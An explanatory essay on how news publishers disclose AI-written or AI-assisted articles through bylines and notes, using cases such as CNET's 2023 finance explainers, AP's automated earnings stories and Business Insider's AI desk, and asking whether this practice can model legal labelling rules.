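# Can newsroom bylines and disclaimers serve as a model for mandatory labelling of AI-generated text?

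## What does a byline tell readers, and what would a legal label add?

AI disclosure in journalism means telling readers that software wrote, or helped write, an article. News publishers do this in the byline, which names the writer, in an editor's note, which briefly explains how the publisher made or changed the article, and in general policies on their websites. Most of this disclosure has been voluntary. Legislators now require or propose labels on some AI-generated text, and some of their rules apply to people outside journalism. Newsroom practice is the obvious precedent because publishers have attached such notes since at least 2014. Whether it is a good precedent depends on what readers get from the notes and how much of the notes' value comes from the editors behind them.

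### Bylines, personal and collective

Newspapers resisted bylines for a long time. *Constrained authors* (2010), by the journalism researcher Zvi Reich, traces four stages. Papers first avoided names to keep an anonymous, authoritative voice. They then printed names when it suited the organisation, later granted them to a select few staff writers, and finally lost control over bylines as reporters pressed for public credit. In The Dish's *A Short History Of The Byline* (2012), the media critic Jack Shafer dates the end of this process to the 1970s, when almost any story longer than five column inches began to carry a name. Reporters wanted bylines for credit, but during the American Civil War General Joseph Hooker had ordered them to sign their dispatches so that he could hold them responsible for what they wrote.

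A byline mainly tells readers who takes responsibility for an article. Fast Company Middle East's *The robot byline is quietly disappearing* paraphrases this well as "I stand by all these words." Editors, headline writers and news agencies all put words into an article, so a byline has never meant that the named person chose every one of them.

Reporters at the Sacramento Bee, a Californian daily, understood their bylines in that sense in 2026. The paper's owner, McClatchy, had introduced a "content scaling agent", a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude and turns a reporter's story into further versions for particular audiences. Union members withheld their names from the tool's output, and CapRadio (2026) reported that more than 30 of the Bee's 40 journalists joined the protest. Ariane Lange, the vice chair of their union, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026)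 that the reporters did not want the public to think they had signed off on the output.

A collective byline names a desk or a brand instead of a person. The best-known example in this field is "CNET Money", which the technology site CNET put on AI-generated finance articles, but newspapers left editorials unsigned long before that. Readers learn from a collective byline which company answers for the text, but almost nothing about how the company made it. The Bee now runs stories from the new tool under "The Sacramento Bee staff" or the editor's name, in both cases with a few words about AI assistance. The Centre Daily Times, a non-union McClatchy paper in Pennsylvania, credits the reporter, followed by "Produced with AI assistance". Stories from one tool at one company therefore carry three different credits, depending largely on the local union contract.

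A byline can also appear on text that no person wrote. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes an AI-generated "ghost" reporter that took over a dismissed journalist's byline.

### The first notes about automation

Publishers began to write notes about automation before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, could produce a usable article. Automated news in the 2010s used templates. People wrote sentences with gaps in advance, and software filled the gaps from a data feed. Columbia Journalism Review's guide to automated journalism explains that this worked for fact-based stories with clean, structured and reliable data. Stories about earthquakes and company earnings both met these conditions.

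At 6:25 a.m. on 17 March 2014, an earthquake woke Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the Los Angeles Times. His program Quakebot had already picked up an alert from the US Geological Survey (USGS), put the details into a template and left a draft in the paper's publishing system. Schwencke glanced over the draft and pressed "publish". He told Slate (2014) that he thought the story was up within three minutes. It ran under his byline, with a note that credited the USGS and added that "this post was created by an algorithm written by the author" (Beaujon, 2014). Editors and reporters then added context.

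The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, did the same thing on a much larger scale. Its reporters had been writing about 300 short earnings reports a quarter. In June 2014, AP announced that software from Automated Insights would write them instead, using figures from Zacks Investment Research, and that it could deliver up to 4,400 a quarter (Colford, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*). By January 2015, output had reached 3,000 a quarter. Poynter (2015) reported that Automated Insights claimed these stories had "far fewer errors" than the ones journalists wrote, but gave no count.

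Each AP story carried a sentence stating that Automated Insights had generated it automatically from Zacks data. Readers could learn from this who made the software and where the numbers came from, but not whether a person had read the story. Someone was reading the stories in July 2014, as AP's managing editor Lou Ferrara confirmed to Beaujon in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. AP planned to check every story at first and move to spot checks once it had worked out the problems, and the note would be accurate in either case.

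Other publishers disclosed less. Poynter (2016) reported that Reich and his colleague Tal Montal analysed 174 automated stories from 12 websites and found that editors credited them inconsistently. Montal described their grading in an interview, *When data writes…who is the author?*. Sites earned "full transparency" for a byline with a full note about the algorithm, "partial" for a byline that named the software or its vendor without a note, and "low" for a byline that named only the news organisation. Sites with no byline were graded as having none.

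Everyone Montal and Reich interviewed regarded a human or the organisation as the author, never the algorithm. Most saw no need for a special crediting policy but believed readers had a right to know about the automation. Montal conceded that most interviewees came from organisations that already disclosed fully, so the wider industry may have cared less about disclosure.

### What stands behind the note

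An anonymous website could easily copy AP's note word for word. AP's version deserved more trust because an editor there could refuse a bad story and AP had to correct its mistakes under its own name.

A false earthquake report in June 2017 tested both safeguards, review before publication and correction afterwards. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology were updating the record of a 1925 earthquake near Santa Barbara when the USGS system accidentally sent an alert, and the Los Angeles Times's Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake as breaking news. A spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication, but that day the review either did not take place or did not catch the error. The correction worked better. The paper deleted its tweet, said publicly that an algorithm had written the story from a false alert, and updated the article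 five times in less than a day.

People outside the newsroom can also complain to press councils and similar bodies. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) applies its Editors' Code to everything its members publish, whatever tools they used. Writing for IPSO in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, Steigenberger says that the publisher is always responsible and must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Montal lists lawsuits among the possible consequences of automated news, along with vicarious liability, which makes a publisher answerable for what others do on its behalf. Newspapers that depend on returning readers also risk losing their reputation, but this is a weak sanction for a site that can reopen under another name.

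Published AI policies are a looser commitment. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the American journalists' union, complains in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that newsrooms can change their guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. His complaint partly fits The New York Times. Its published principles forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but its managers have been reluctant to put that rule into a union contract because they want flexibility as the technology changes. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the smaller British regulator Impress also calls its own AI guidance neither binding nor enforceable, but adds that a publisher who has thought the guidance through may defend a complaint more successfully.

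### Three messages that readers run together

A line about AI can tell readers how a text was made, who answers for it, or whether it is accurate. Disclosing the first two does not guarantee accuracy. In the 2017 earthquake story, the Times was open about the algorithm and took responsibility for the result, but the story reported a 92-year-old earthquake as news.

The Swiss Press Council's guidelines of January 2024 treat responsibility and labelling separately. One point gives journalists and editors ultimate responsibility for AI-generated material and requires them to review it before publication. Another asks them to label it, so they are expected to do both.

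Notes in daily use are often less careful. The Sacramento Bee publishes dozens of posts a day from an earthquake bot and a wildfire bot. The note on these posts used to describe software that fits structured data into templates, and ended with a joke that no human journalist was harmed. The newer version, which SFist (2026) quotes, mentions AI that works from "templates created, reviewed and edited by journalists". Strictly, this means that journalists reviewed the templates, but a hurried reader will probably conclude that they reviewed the post and so that somebody checked that the earthquake happened. In one week of March 2026, the bots reported several earthquakes that had not happened, after false USGS alerts, and placed a wildfire in Ventura County that was apparently in Valencia County, New Mexico. The paper corrected the wildfire post, but the earthquake posts were still online when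 SFist wrote about them.

Experiments suggest that people treat a label about how content was made as a hint about whether it is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some labelled and some not. In the first, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and the label "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Every image was misleading, so the participants' suspicion was justified, but it would not be for an accurate article. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that much of what AI generates misleads nobody, while people make plenty of misleading content without it. Labels may also affect text differently, because viewers tend to take pictures as evidence that something happened.

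Errors can cause harm even when the text is labelled. The Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, published an AI-compiled list that described a brewery as closing, although the paper's own reporters had correctly written that it would stay open. The co-owner told The Stranger that sales have since been down by 20 to 50 per cent, depending on the month. Labelling the list "Produced with AI assistance" would have been accurate but would not have helped the brewery.

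### Generated or assisted, visible or machine-readable

Here, "AI-generated text" means text whose wording came mainly from an AI system, even if a person edited it afterwards. "AI-assisted text" means text that a person mainly wrote, using AI for tasks such as research, translation or polishing. The people who dispute this boundary have a stake in where it falls. McClatchy's executives pitched their tool to staff as "Grammarly on steroids", according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, likening it to a spelling and style checker. The reporters who withheld their bylines regard its output as AI-generated.

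Montal and Reich had made a similar distinction for template-based software. They wanted the programmer or software vendor in the byline of a fully automated story, and the journalist in the byline of a joint one, with a note identifying which paragraph, chart or map the algorithm had made. This is workable when the software contributes a separate block, but much harder when a reporter drafts, a chatbot rewrites and an editor changes half of it back. A bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2026 would require a label on news content that AI "substantially composed". The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann objects that nobody in a newsroom can be sure what "substantially" covers.

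All the notes so far are visible labels. A machine-readable mark can be detected by software but is normally invisible to readers. It may be metadata, which EPIC, an American privacy organisation, describes as data embedded in a file that describe its content, or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself. Metadata suit photographs better than prose, because copying text from a web page into an email leaves the metadata behind.

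### The six parts of a disclosure rule

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied laws that force organisations to publish information, from nutrition labels to company accounts. In *International Transparency* (2007), a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*, they find the same elements in all these laws: a purpose, specified disclosers, a defined scope of information, a structure and vehicle for it, and enforcement. For labels on text, it helps to divide these elements further, into six parts. AP's earnings stories had all six, though AP never had to write most of them down.

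| Part | What it settles | AP's earnings stories in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact that brings the duty into play | Software wrote the story |
| Wording | What the label has to state | Automatic generation, the software company, the data supplier |
| Placement | Where the reader meets the label | In a note attached to each story |
| Who must disclose | The person or company under the duty | AP, by its own choice |
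| Checking | How anyone finds out that a label is missing or wrong | AP's own staff |
| Penalty | What follows a breach | Nothing formal; a loss of trust among customers |

The table omits purpose because a legislator has to decide which of the three messages the label should carry before settling the other parts. Labelling of genetically modified food, which also tells people how producers made something, is a warning example from Fung, Graham and Weil. They judged it costly and, so far, unsuccessful. Governments could not agree whether the process posed a risk that warranted disclosure, or what form the disclosure should take.

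A statute would change the last three rows of the table most. It could require disclosure from publishers who would rather say nothing, have an outside authority check compliance, and impose fines for violations. It could also standardize the wording, so that readers no longer see three different credits for the same tool. Schleuss supports the New York bill for roughly these reasons. He thinks it would hold newsrooms to promises they have already made.

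However, a law cannot supply an editor. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by exempting those who have one. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Deployers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest only if it has had no human review or editorial control, according to the Commission's summary in the European Office of Cyprus' *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. To qualify for the exemption, someone must also hold editorial responsibility, which means answering for the decision to publish. A newspaper with working editors can therefore often omit the label, while the duty falls on unreviewed texts, which lack what made AP's note credible. This leaves open whether the law can require people without editors to follow a practice that depends on editors.

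## What did CNET's byline and notes tell readers?

CNET had working editors and mentioned them in every note it put on its AI-generated finance articles in January 2023, so the episode helps show how far an editor's involvement makes a note trustworthy. A reader who looked hard enough could learn that software had drafted an article and that staff had checked it. The information about the software was true, but the information about the checking was much less useful, because CNET later corrected more than half of the articles.

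### Explainers written for search engines

CNET is an American technology site that dates from the 1990s. The broadcaster CBS bought it for $1.8 billion in 2008 and sold it to Red Ventures for $500 million in 2020. The Verge explained in January 2023 that Red Ventures publishes articles designed to rank highly in Google searches for things people may be about to buy. The articles carry affiliate links, which earn the publisher a fee when a reader clicks through and signs up. Industry sites put the fee for a new credit card at around $250, and The New York Times had reported up to $900. At those rates, an article called "Can You Buy a Gift Card With a Credit Card?" can pay for itself with very few sign-ups, and with even fewer if it is cheaper to produce.

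CNET Money, the site's personal finance desk, began using AI to draft articles in November 2022. The first, "What Is a Credit Card Charge-Off?", appeared on 11 November under the byline "CNET Money Staff", according to Gizmodo's *CNET Has Been Quietly Publishing AI-Written Articles for Months*. By mid-January there were 77, about 1 per cent of CNET's output in that period. CNET later said that editors generated an outline, the tool produced a draft, and editors expanded and corrected it. Red Ventures had built the tool itself. Editors could choose which websites the tool drew on and mix its sentences with their own, according to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023).

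### Three wordings in two days

Gael Breton, an online marketer, noticed the articles and tweeted about them on 11 January 2023, and Futurism, a technology news site, picked up the story. CNET dropped "Staff" from the byline on the day of the tweet, according to TheWrap's *CNET Removes the Word ‘Staff’ From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories*. CNET also rewrote the note at about the same time, apparently twice.

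| When | On the software | On the people | Where readers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until about 11 January 2023 | "generated using automation technology" | "thoroughly edited and fact-checked by an editor on our editorial staff" | Behind the byline "CNET Money Staff", on hovering over it |
| Seen on 12 January | "created using an AI engine" | "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by our editorial staff" | On the author page, after a click on "CNET Money Staff" |
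| From 12 January | "assisted by an AI engine" | Unchanged | With the byline "CNET Money", without hovering |
| By June 2023 | "An earlier version of this article was assisted by an AI engine" | "substantially updated by a staff writer" | At the foot of the article, under a staff writer's name |

The January dates come from news sites that quoted the notes, so CNET may have written each wording earlier than its date. The Shortcut's *CNET comes clean about its use of AI writers* gives "generated using automation technology" as the text behind the old byline. Shacknews' *CNET has reportedly been publishing financial articles using AI tech* quoted "created" on 12 January, when the author page still had the word "Staff". The same day, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo (2023), announced the new byline and gave the "assisted" wording in *CNET Is Experimenting With an AI Assist. Here's Why*.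 Boing Boing (2023) quoted that wording a day later. "Created" therefore probably came before "assisted" and did not last long. It may have overlapped with "generated", since one wording could have been in the hover text while the other was on the author page.

"Automation technology" is the vaguest of these phrases. Pixel Envy's *Titles Owned by Red Ventures Are Publishing Articles Generated by AI* quotes Futurism's reporter Frank Landymore, who called it "a stylistic euphemism for AI". A reader who knew AP's earnings stories could reasonably assume that CNET was also filling in templates. "Created using an AI engine" is much plainer, because it names AI and gives it the main role. "Assisted by an AI engine" still names AI but presents it as a helper, without identifying whom it helped. CNET departed from that description in its review of 25 January, which told readers that the disclosure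 "clearly says" the story was created in part with AI. That is closer to the wording CNET had dropped.

CNET also changed the half of the note about people, dropping "thoroughly" and replacing "an editor" with "our editorial staff". The new phrase is a little less specific, although Guglielmo pointed out that CNET always named the story's editor too.

The note's placement mattered at least as much as its wording. Readers can't hover with a mouse on a phone, so many could have found the original note only by tapping the byline. Few people tap a "Staff" byline to check who wrote an article. Guglielmo promised that readers would no longer need to hover, but Boing Boing wrote on 13 January that the explanation appeared only after readers clicked through to the author's profile.

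The byline "CNET Money Staff" gave readers a false idea of who had written the articles. Changing it to "CNET Money" removed that false idea but didn't tell readers who or what had written them. The new byline did help readers who knew what it meant to find the AI-generated articles, since they all ran under it, though CNET may not have intended this.

### $300 or $10,300

Guglielmo's statement named "What Is Compound Interest?" as an example of the new explainers. Futurism found three errors in that explainer and described them in *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023).

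Compound interest is interest on both the original deposit and the interest already added. CNET gave the example of a $10,000 deposit at 3 per cent, compounded once a year, and told readers that they would "earn $10,300" after one year. That figure is the final balance ($10,000 × 1.03), which includes the deposit. The interest earned is $300, so the figure CNET gave was about 34 times too high.

The arithmetic was correct, but the word "earn" was wrong. An editor who checked the sum and skimmed the sentence could easily have missed the error. Gizmodo noted that a second example, based on the first, repeated it.

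The article also claimed that a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4 per cent pays a flat $1,000 in interest a year. Borrowers normally owe interest only on the unpaid balance. On a five-year loan with monthly payments, the interest comes to about $916 in the first year and less in every later year. The total is roughly $2,600, compared with $5,000 at a flat $1,000 a year. A reader who believed the article would also not realise that paying off such a loan early saves money.

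The third error was about certificates of deposit, savings products that discourage withdrawals before a set date. The article stated that a one-year certificate compounds only once, but Futurism quickly found one from Chase that compounds daily and one from Capital One that compounds monthly. CNET itself then found another mistake, about the difference between an annual percentage rate and an annual percentage yield.

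These mistakes are worse because they concern basic finance. People who look up what compound interest is are the least likely to notice that the answer is wrong.

### The audit and the copied sentences

After Futurism asked about the errors, CNET put a new editors' note on top of almost all the AI-generated articles: "We are currently reviewing this story for accuracy." This was arguably the most useful note of the episode, because it gave readers a reason not to rely on the article yet. On Friday 20 January, executives told staff they were pausing the tool.

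CNET published the results of its audit on 25 January. It admitted that a small number of articles needed substantial correction and that several had minor problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language, but it gave no total. The Verge's reporters counted corrections on 41 of the 77 articles (53 per cent), according to Roush's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (2023).

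The figure shows that the fact-checking described in the notes missed something in more than half of the articles. Nobody ran the same audit on 77 articles by CNET's human writers, so we can't conclude from it that AI drafts were worse. The figure also mixes trivial corrections with serious ones, though transposed numbers are not obviously trivial in an article about money.

Some corrections dealt with copying. In *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023), Futurism compared passages from the AI-generated articles with older ones from Forbes Advisor, Investopedia and CNET's sister site Bankrate. Where Forbes Advisor had written that overdraft fees "need not be the norm", the CNET article stated that they "don't have to be a common consequence". Jeff Schatten, a professor at Washington and Lee University who studies misconduct involving AI, said the examples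 "clearly" amounted to plagiarism.

CNET said that in a handful of stories an editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had failed. It added corrections to some articles saying it had "replaced phrases that were not entirely original". Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* argued that software cannot be guilty of plagiarism and that the editors were at fault. This seems right. The philosopher Antony Aumann told Futurism that he regards plagiarism as a kind of lying, in which someone presents something as their own when it is not. If a byline means that CNET stands by the words, then "CNET Money" above a reworded Forbes sentence misled even readers who knew about the AI.

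### "We did it quietly"

Guglielmo defended the project on the staff call of 20 January. "We didn't do it in secret," she said. "We did it quietly." Her defence is partly fair, because the disclosure existed before anyone complained, and the project came to light because readers noticed that disclosure.

She also had a reason for writing "AI assist", because an editor with expertise in the topic reviewed, checked and edited every article after the engine had compiled a draft or gathered some of the information. Whether that makes the articles AI-assisted depends on how much of the wording the editors replaced, which readers can't check because CNET never published the drafts.

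Guglielmo's best argument was that writers had "conflated" the AI tool with an older one. Red Ventures had long used software to insert current figures into stories about mortgage and refinancing rates. A former employee told The Verge that this was Wordsmith, the product AP used for its earnings stories, and that staff called it "Mortgotron". The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half* treated the two tools as one and concluded that the AI experiment had lasted at least 18 months. Guglielmo also said that Bloomberg, The Wall Street Journal and others had been inserting numbers into stories for a very long time.

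She was right that the tools carry different risks. A template can print a wrong rate if the data are wrong, but its sentences need checking only once. A drafting tool writes new sentences for each article, so an editor has to check every claim each time, down to the verb "earn".

The distinction also counts against CNET. Its original note called the drafting tool "automation technology", which better describes the mortgage templates. Red Ventures, unlike AP, had not disclosed its templates. CNET's mortgage stories ran under the name of Justin Jaffe, the managing editor of CNET Money. They did not appear on his ordinary author page, but on a separate page in his name that listed nothing else.

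### Why the promise of checking was the weaker half

CNET's statement that it used an AI tool was much more reliable than its claim that staff had fact-checked the articles. CNET knew for certain whether it had used the tool, the answer was the same for all 77 articles, and CNET had little to gain from admitting that it had. The quality of fact-checking varies from article to article, readers cannot see it, and the claim makes the publisher look good. CNET attached the same fact-checking sentence to every article and would have done so whether the editor had spent two hours or ten minutes on the article.

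The claim that an editor had reviewed the compound-interest article may have been literally true. Futurism acknowledged that an editor might well have reviewed it, and an editor can review a draft and still miss three errors.

Red Ventures knew the tool had problems before launching it on CNET. *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say* describes a meeting in October 2022, a month before the launch, at which executives reviewed the results of internal tests. The tool wrote faster than people, but its drafts took much longer to edit than a staff writer's. It produced plausible sentences that were wrong, and it was known to plagiarise. Careful editing would therefore have used up much of the time the tool saved. Affiliate income gave the company little reason to spend that time, since a click on a credit card link earns the same fee whether or not the article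 is accurate.

Futurism offered another explanation, that editors facing a stream of machine-written explainers stop paying attention, as some safety drivers in self-driving cars do. This is plausible, but the volume was low, at 77 articles in about ten weeks, or fewer than two per working day. Fluency may have mattered more, because editors slow down when a draft is clumsy, and these drafts read smoothly.

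The promise of fact-checking could also do harm that the admission of AI use could not, because it would reassure readers wary of AI and give them less reason to question the $10,300.

### The notes as a disclosure rule

CNET's practice in January 2023 was poor on nearly all six parts of a disclosure rule. It required disclosure only when one desk used one tool, which left out the mortgage templates and possibly more. Rae Hodge, a senior editor, wrote in a farewell email that the company was sending subscribers of a cybersecurity newsletter unattributed AI-written text with errors that "could cause direct harm to readers".

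CNET also controlled the wording and placement of its AI disclosures, and changed both under pressure. It then put notes where few readers needed them. In *After Scandal, CNET Adds Strange Disclaimer to Human-Written Articles About AI*, Maggie Harrison Dupré found a note about the AI-generated finance explainers at the foot of a human-written story about the musician Nick Cave. The note made sense as a declaration of interest, since CNET was using a technology it also covered, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that AI had written the story. CNET also applied the note unevenly, leaving it off a story about a Boston Dynamics robot.

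The company decided what to disclose, while most of its journalists did not know which articles needed a note. Staff told The Verge that they sometimes could not tell an AI-generated article from a colleague's. A Bankrate article first published in May under a human writer's name later listed an AI author, though its content was the same. No labelling rule can be applied reliably if a newsroom cannot tell which of its own articles are AI-generated.

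Outsiders had to check the articles, which they could find by the shared byline and test with a calculator and a search engine. CNET's admission that it had used AI made that use easier to confirm, and it also brought the scrutiny. A publisher might conclude from this that disclosing nothing would have been safer.

CNET faced no formal penalty, but its reputation suffered. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) excerpts a March 2024 Futurism report on a discussion of the site among Wikipedia editors. One editor objected that CNET had used AI and had also "claimed it was all edited and vetted by people".

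### A better policy and a new owner

In June 2023 CNET published an AI policy and named its tool RAMP, for Responsible AI Machine Partner. Staff writers had already rewritten the old explainers, which ran under their names with a note about the earlier version. CNET stated in the policy that none of its stories had been or would be written completely by AI. Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback* observed that the policy still allowed RAMP to generate explanatory material for a person to check and edit, which sounds very much like the original project. CNET's journalists, who were forming a union, asked for the right to remove their bylines, as the Sacramento Bee's reporters would do three years later.

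The policy from CNET (2023), as updated in July 2024, requires text from the in-house tools to be disclosed in a secondary byline at the top of the story. The trigger for disclosure is broader but vaguer, because readers should know if AI generated "any significant portion" of the information, beyond standard uses such as autocorrect or transcription. According to the policy, CNET was not actively publishing new work with RAMP in the byline. The policy includes no outside check or penalty.

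A month later, Red Ventures sold CNET and its sister site ZDNET to Ziff Davis for more than $100 million, according to *ZDNET hires Picaro as editor in chief* (Roush, 2026). Red Ventures had paid $500 million for CNET alone. The 77 finance articles can explain little of the difference, because Red Ventures had laid off dozens of people at CNET in 2022 and the whole media industry was struggling.

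The July 2024 text therefore records the previous owner's rules, but its ideas have survived at Ziff Davis. PCMag, which the group also owns, has a policy called *Our mission* that requires all content to be "factual, original, and edited by a human", almost the same wording as CNET's first principle. It also asks for clear disclosure of AI-generated text and images. Both policies put the promise of human editing before the disclosure of AI.

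## How do news publishers disclose AI use now, and how often?

Some publishers now go further than CNET did and name AI in the byline. Others invent a reporter to represent the software, add a note under a human name, or mention AI only on a policy page. All of these practices seem to be uncommon. Researchers checked 100 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 that a detector had classified as AI-generated and found a disclosure on only five.

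### From an AI byline to silence

| Form | Example | What a reader can learn from the article |
|---|---|---|
| AI byline | Business Insider, December 2025 | That AI drafted it |
| Invented persona | Express in Cologne, since 2023 | A name, which leads to an explanation |
| Human byline with a note | Fortune, since 2025 | That AI helped with the draft and an editor checked it |
| Site-wide policy only | L'Express, October 2026 | Nothing |
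| No disclosure | Most AI-generated articles in American newspapers | Nothing |

Business Insider, an American business news site, has the plainest byline of these. An author page for "Business Insider AI" appeared in October 2025, before any articles ran under that name. Roush (2025), in *Business Insider to begin publishing AI-authored stories*, quotes the page's explanation that the byline "uses generative AI tools to draft news stories" and that human staff edit them and are responsible for their accuracy and fairness. The journalists' union learned of the plan from that page. In a statement reproduced in *Business Insider union slams AI effort* (Roush, 2025), the union objected that it was unclear whether the human editors would be union members.

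A month-long pilot began on 4 December. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, described the method in a staff memo published by Roush (2025). A customised version of ChatGPT writes a story in the house style, using only a piece of news and stories that staff have selected from the site's archive. An editor then works on the draft. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* lists obituaries of chief executives, politics briefs and the latest Powerball jackpot among the results. Heller reasoned that extra reporting would not necessarily "add a ton of value" to such stories.

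"Business Insider AI News Desk" is a collective byline, as "CNET Money" was, but readers can understand it without hovering over it or knowing its history. But the site doesn't use it for every AI draft. Heller has reportedly told journalists they may write first drafts with AI, and suggested that the site won't tell readers when they do. Hart, in *Business Insider reportedly says journalists can use AI to write drafts*, attributes this to the media newsletter Status.

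So two articles on the site could contain the same proportion of AI wording, one under an AI byline and the other under a reporter's name with no note. This difference is arguably justified, because the reporter gathered the facts and can answer for them, while the AI desk did no reporting. If a byline means "I stand by all these words", a reporter can honestly put her name to sentences that a chatbot drafted and she checked. But readers can find out how the article was made only from the one with the AI byline.

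Express, a tabloid in Cologne, has by contrast given its software a woman's name, Klara Indernach, whose initials are the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence, *KI*. The Audiencers' *Bringing AI to a 400 year old media group* describes her as a blond, blue-eyed young woman who appears at journalism conferences. Express explains in her website profile that the name stands for texts made with the help of AI. According to World of Print, the software follows the editorial team's instructions and scans trends for topics the site has missed. Articles under Klara's name make up 6 per cent of those on the site and receive 5.2 per cent of article hits.

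Klara's articles therefore draw about 13 per cent fewer hits than the average article. The gap is small, and the choice of topics could explain it. A gap this small is also consistent with many readers not noticing that Klara is software. To find out, they have to get the pun or open the profile, much as CNET's readers had to hover over the byline. A portrait of a young woman gives readers less reason to check than CNET's "Staff" byline did.

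The third form keeps the journalist's name and adds a note. Fortune, the American business magazine, began doing this in 2025 for stories that generative AI had helped to draft, and it also tells readers that an editor verified the information before publication. Oregon Live, a news site owned by Advance Publications, puts a similar note on weather forecasts: "Generative AI was used to produce a draft of this story". It also names the National Weather Service as the source, as AP named Zacks in 2014, so readers can check the forecast themselves.

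*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) divides such notes into one-line labels and detailed disclosures, which can describe the human oversight, name the responsible editor and explain how to report a mistake. Most of the notes described so far are closer to one-line labels. Detailed disclosures would reflect editorial responsibility more accurately because, unlike "edited by our staff", a named editor and a contact address give readers someone to complain to.

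Other publishers make a general promise instead of labelling individual articles. In October 2026, the French news magazine L'Express announced a ban on AI-generated articles (White, 2026, *L'Express Bans AI-Generated Articles*). A ban is a kind of disclosure, since it lets readers assume that people wrote everything in the magazine. But readers can't tell when the ban has been broken. If an AI-generated article is published despite the ban, the missing label will mislead readers who know about the policy more than readers who don't.

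### Reporters who do not exist

Like Klara, Drew Ortiz, who reviewed products for Sports Illustrated, was an invented person with an artificial portrait. Futurism found in November 2023 that his portrait was for sale on a website that offers AI-generated headshots. Express explains in Klara's profile what she is, but Ortiz's profile on Sports Illustrated's site gave him a biography that said he loved the outdoors. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the articles and said that an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, had assured it that humans wrote them under pen names. Even if that was true, the biography was false and was meant to make readers trust the reviews.

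Publishers can also be deceived about AI use. In August 2025 Business Insider removed two first-person freelance essays by "Margaux Blanchard" after learning that they appeared to be AI-written, TheWrap reported. No labelling policy would have helped, because the editors did not know of any AI use when they published the essays.

Local news sites have produced worse cases. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, spent months watching several local sites in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It found that the centraljersey.com author pages of at least three journalists listed stories they had not written (Deck, 2026, *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*). Unlike Ortiz, these journalists are real and have reputations at stake, since readers will blame them for any mistakes.

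A genuine byline can be uninformative too. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, describes a business news site produced mainly by one person, who writes more than 50 stories a day, apparently with heavy use of AI. Over an eight-hour day, that is one story every ten minutes or less. The byline is correct, but at that speed it can't mean much more than that the named reporter published the story.

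### How much AI is enough for a note

Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Guardian had released guidelines on generative AI by the summer of 2023, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, and many others followed. Large organisations agree that people must remain responsible for what they publish, but differ on when to tell readers they have used AI.

| Organisation and date of the rule | What calls for a note to readers |
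|---|---|
| AP, August 2023 | No general trigger, because staff were not to create publishable content with generative AI |
| Reuters, 2023 | AI use that is material to the result |
| The Guardian, June 2023 | Significant elements generated by AI, which also need a senior editor's permission |
| BBC, October 2023 | Any generative AI output that features in its content or services |
| The New York Times, May 2024 | Substantial use of generative AI, with an explanation of how people limited the risks |

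Suppose a reporter gives a chatbot her notes, it writes 600 words, and she replaces half of them. The BBC's rule calls for disclosure because AI output appears in the article. The Guardian's almost certainly does too, and a senior editor would have had to approve the draft beforehand. At Reuters and the Times, someone would have to judge whether the use was material or substantial, and would probably decide it was. AP's 2023 rule would have forbidden the article. Business Insider would reportedly publish it without a note.

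Now suppose the chatbot only summarised a 200-page government report, and she wrote every word of the article herself from the summary. No AI wording reaches the reader, so the Guardian's and the BBC's rules do not clearly apply, although any mistake in the summary could end up in the story. The Reuters and Times rules could cover this case because they refer to the use of AI and not only to its output. But they are harder to apply, because nobody can tell from the article that AI was used this way.

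A rule based on output is easier to check than one based on use, but it is less closely tied to what might go wrong. None of the five gives a percentage or any other measure of what counts as "significant". That is tolerable inside a newsroom, where a reporter who is unsure can ask the editor who will decide. It is much less helpful to a reader who wants to know whether the publisher has kept its promise.

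Where smaller American newspapers have AI rules, the rules are stricter. One policy requires journalists to disclose "the use of AI and its limitations" whenever an editor approves AI-assisted content for publication. Read literally, this could include a headline suggestion. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, calls generative AI unacceptable for producing content "in all circumstances" and warns staff that editors can fire them for using it. Both examples come from the study that best shows whether newspapers follow such rules.

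### An audit of 186,507 articles

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles by 34,608 writers for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They started from a list of 6,175 newspaper web addresses and kept the 1,528 with working news feeds. About twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each.

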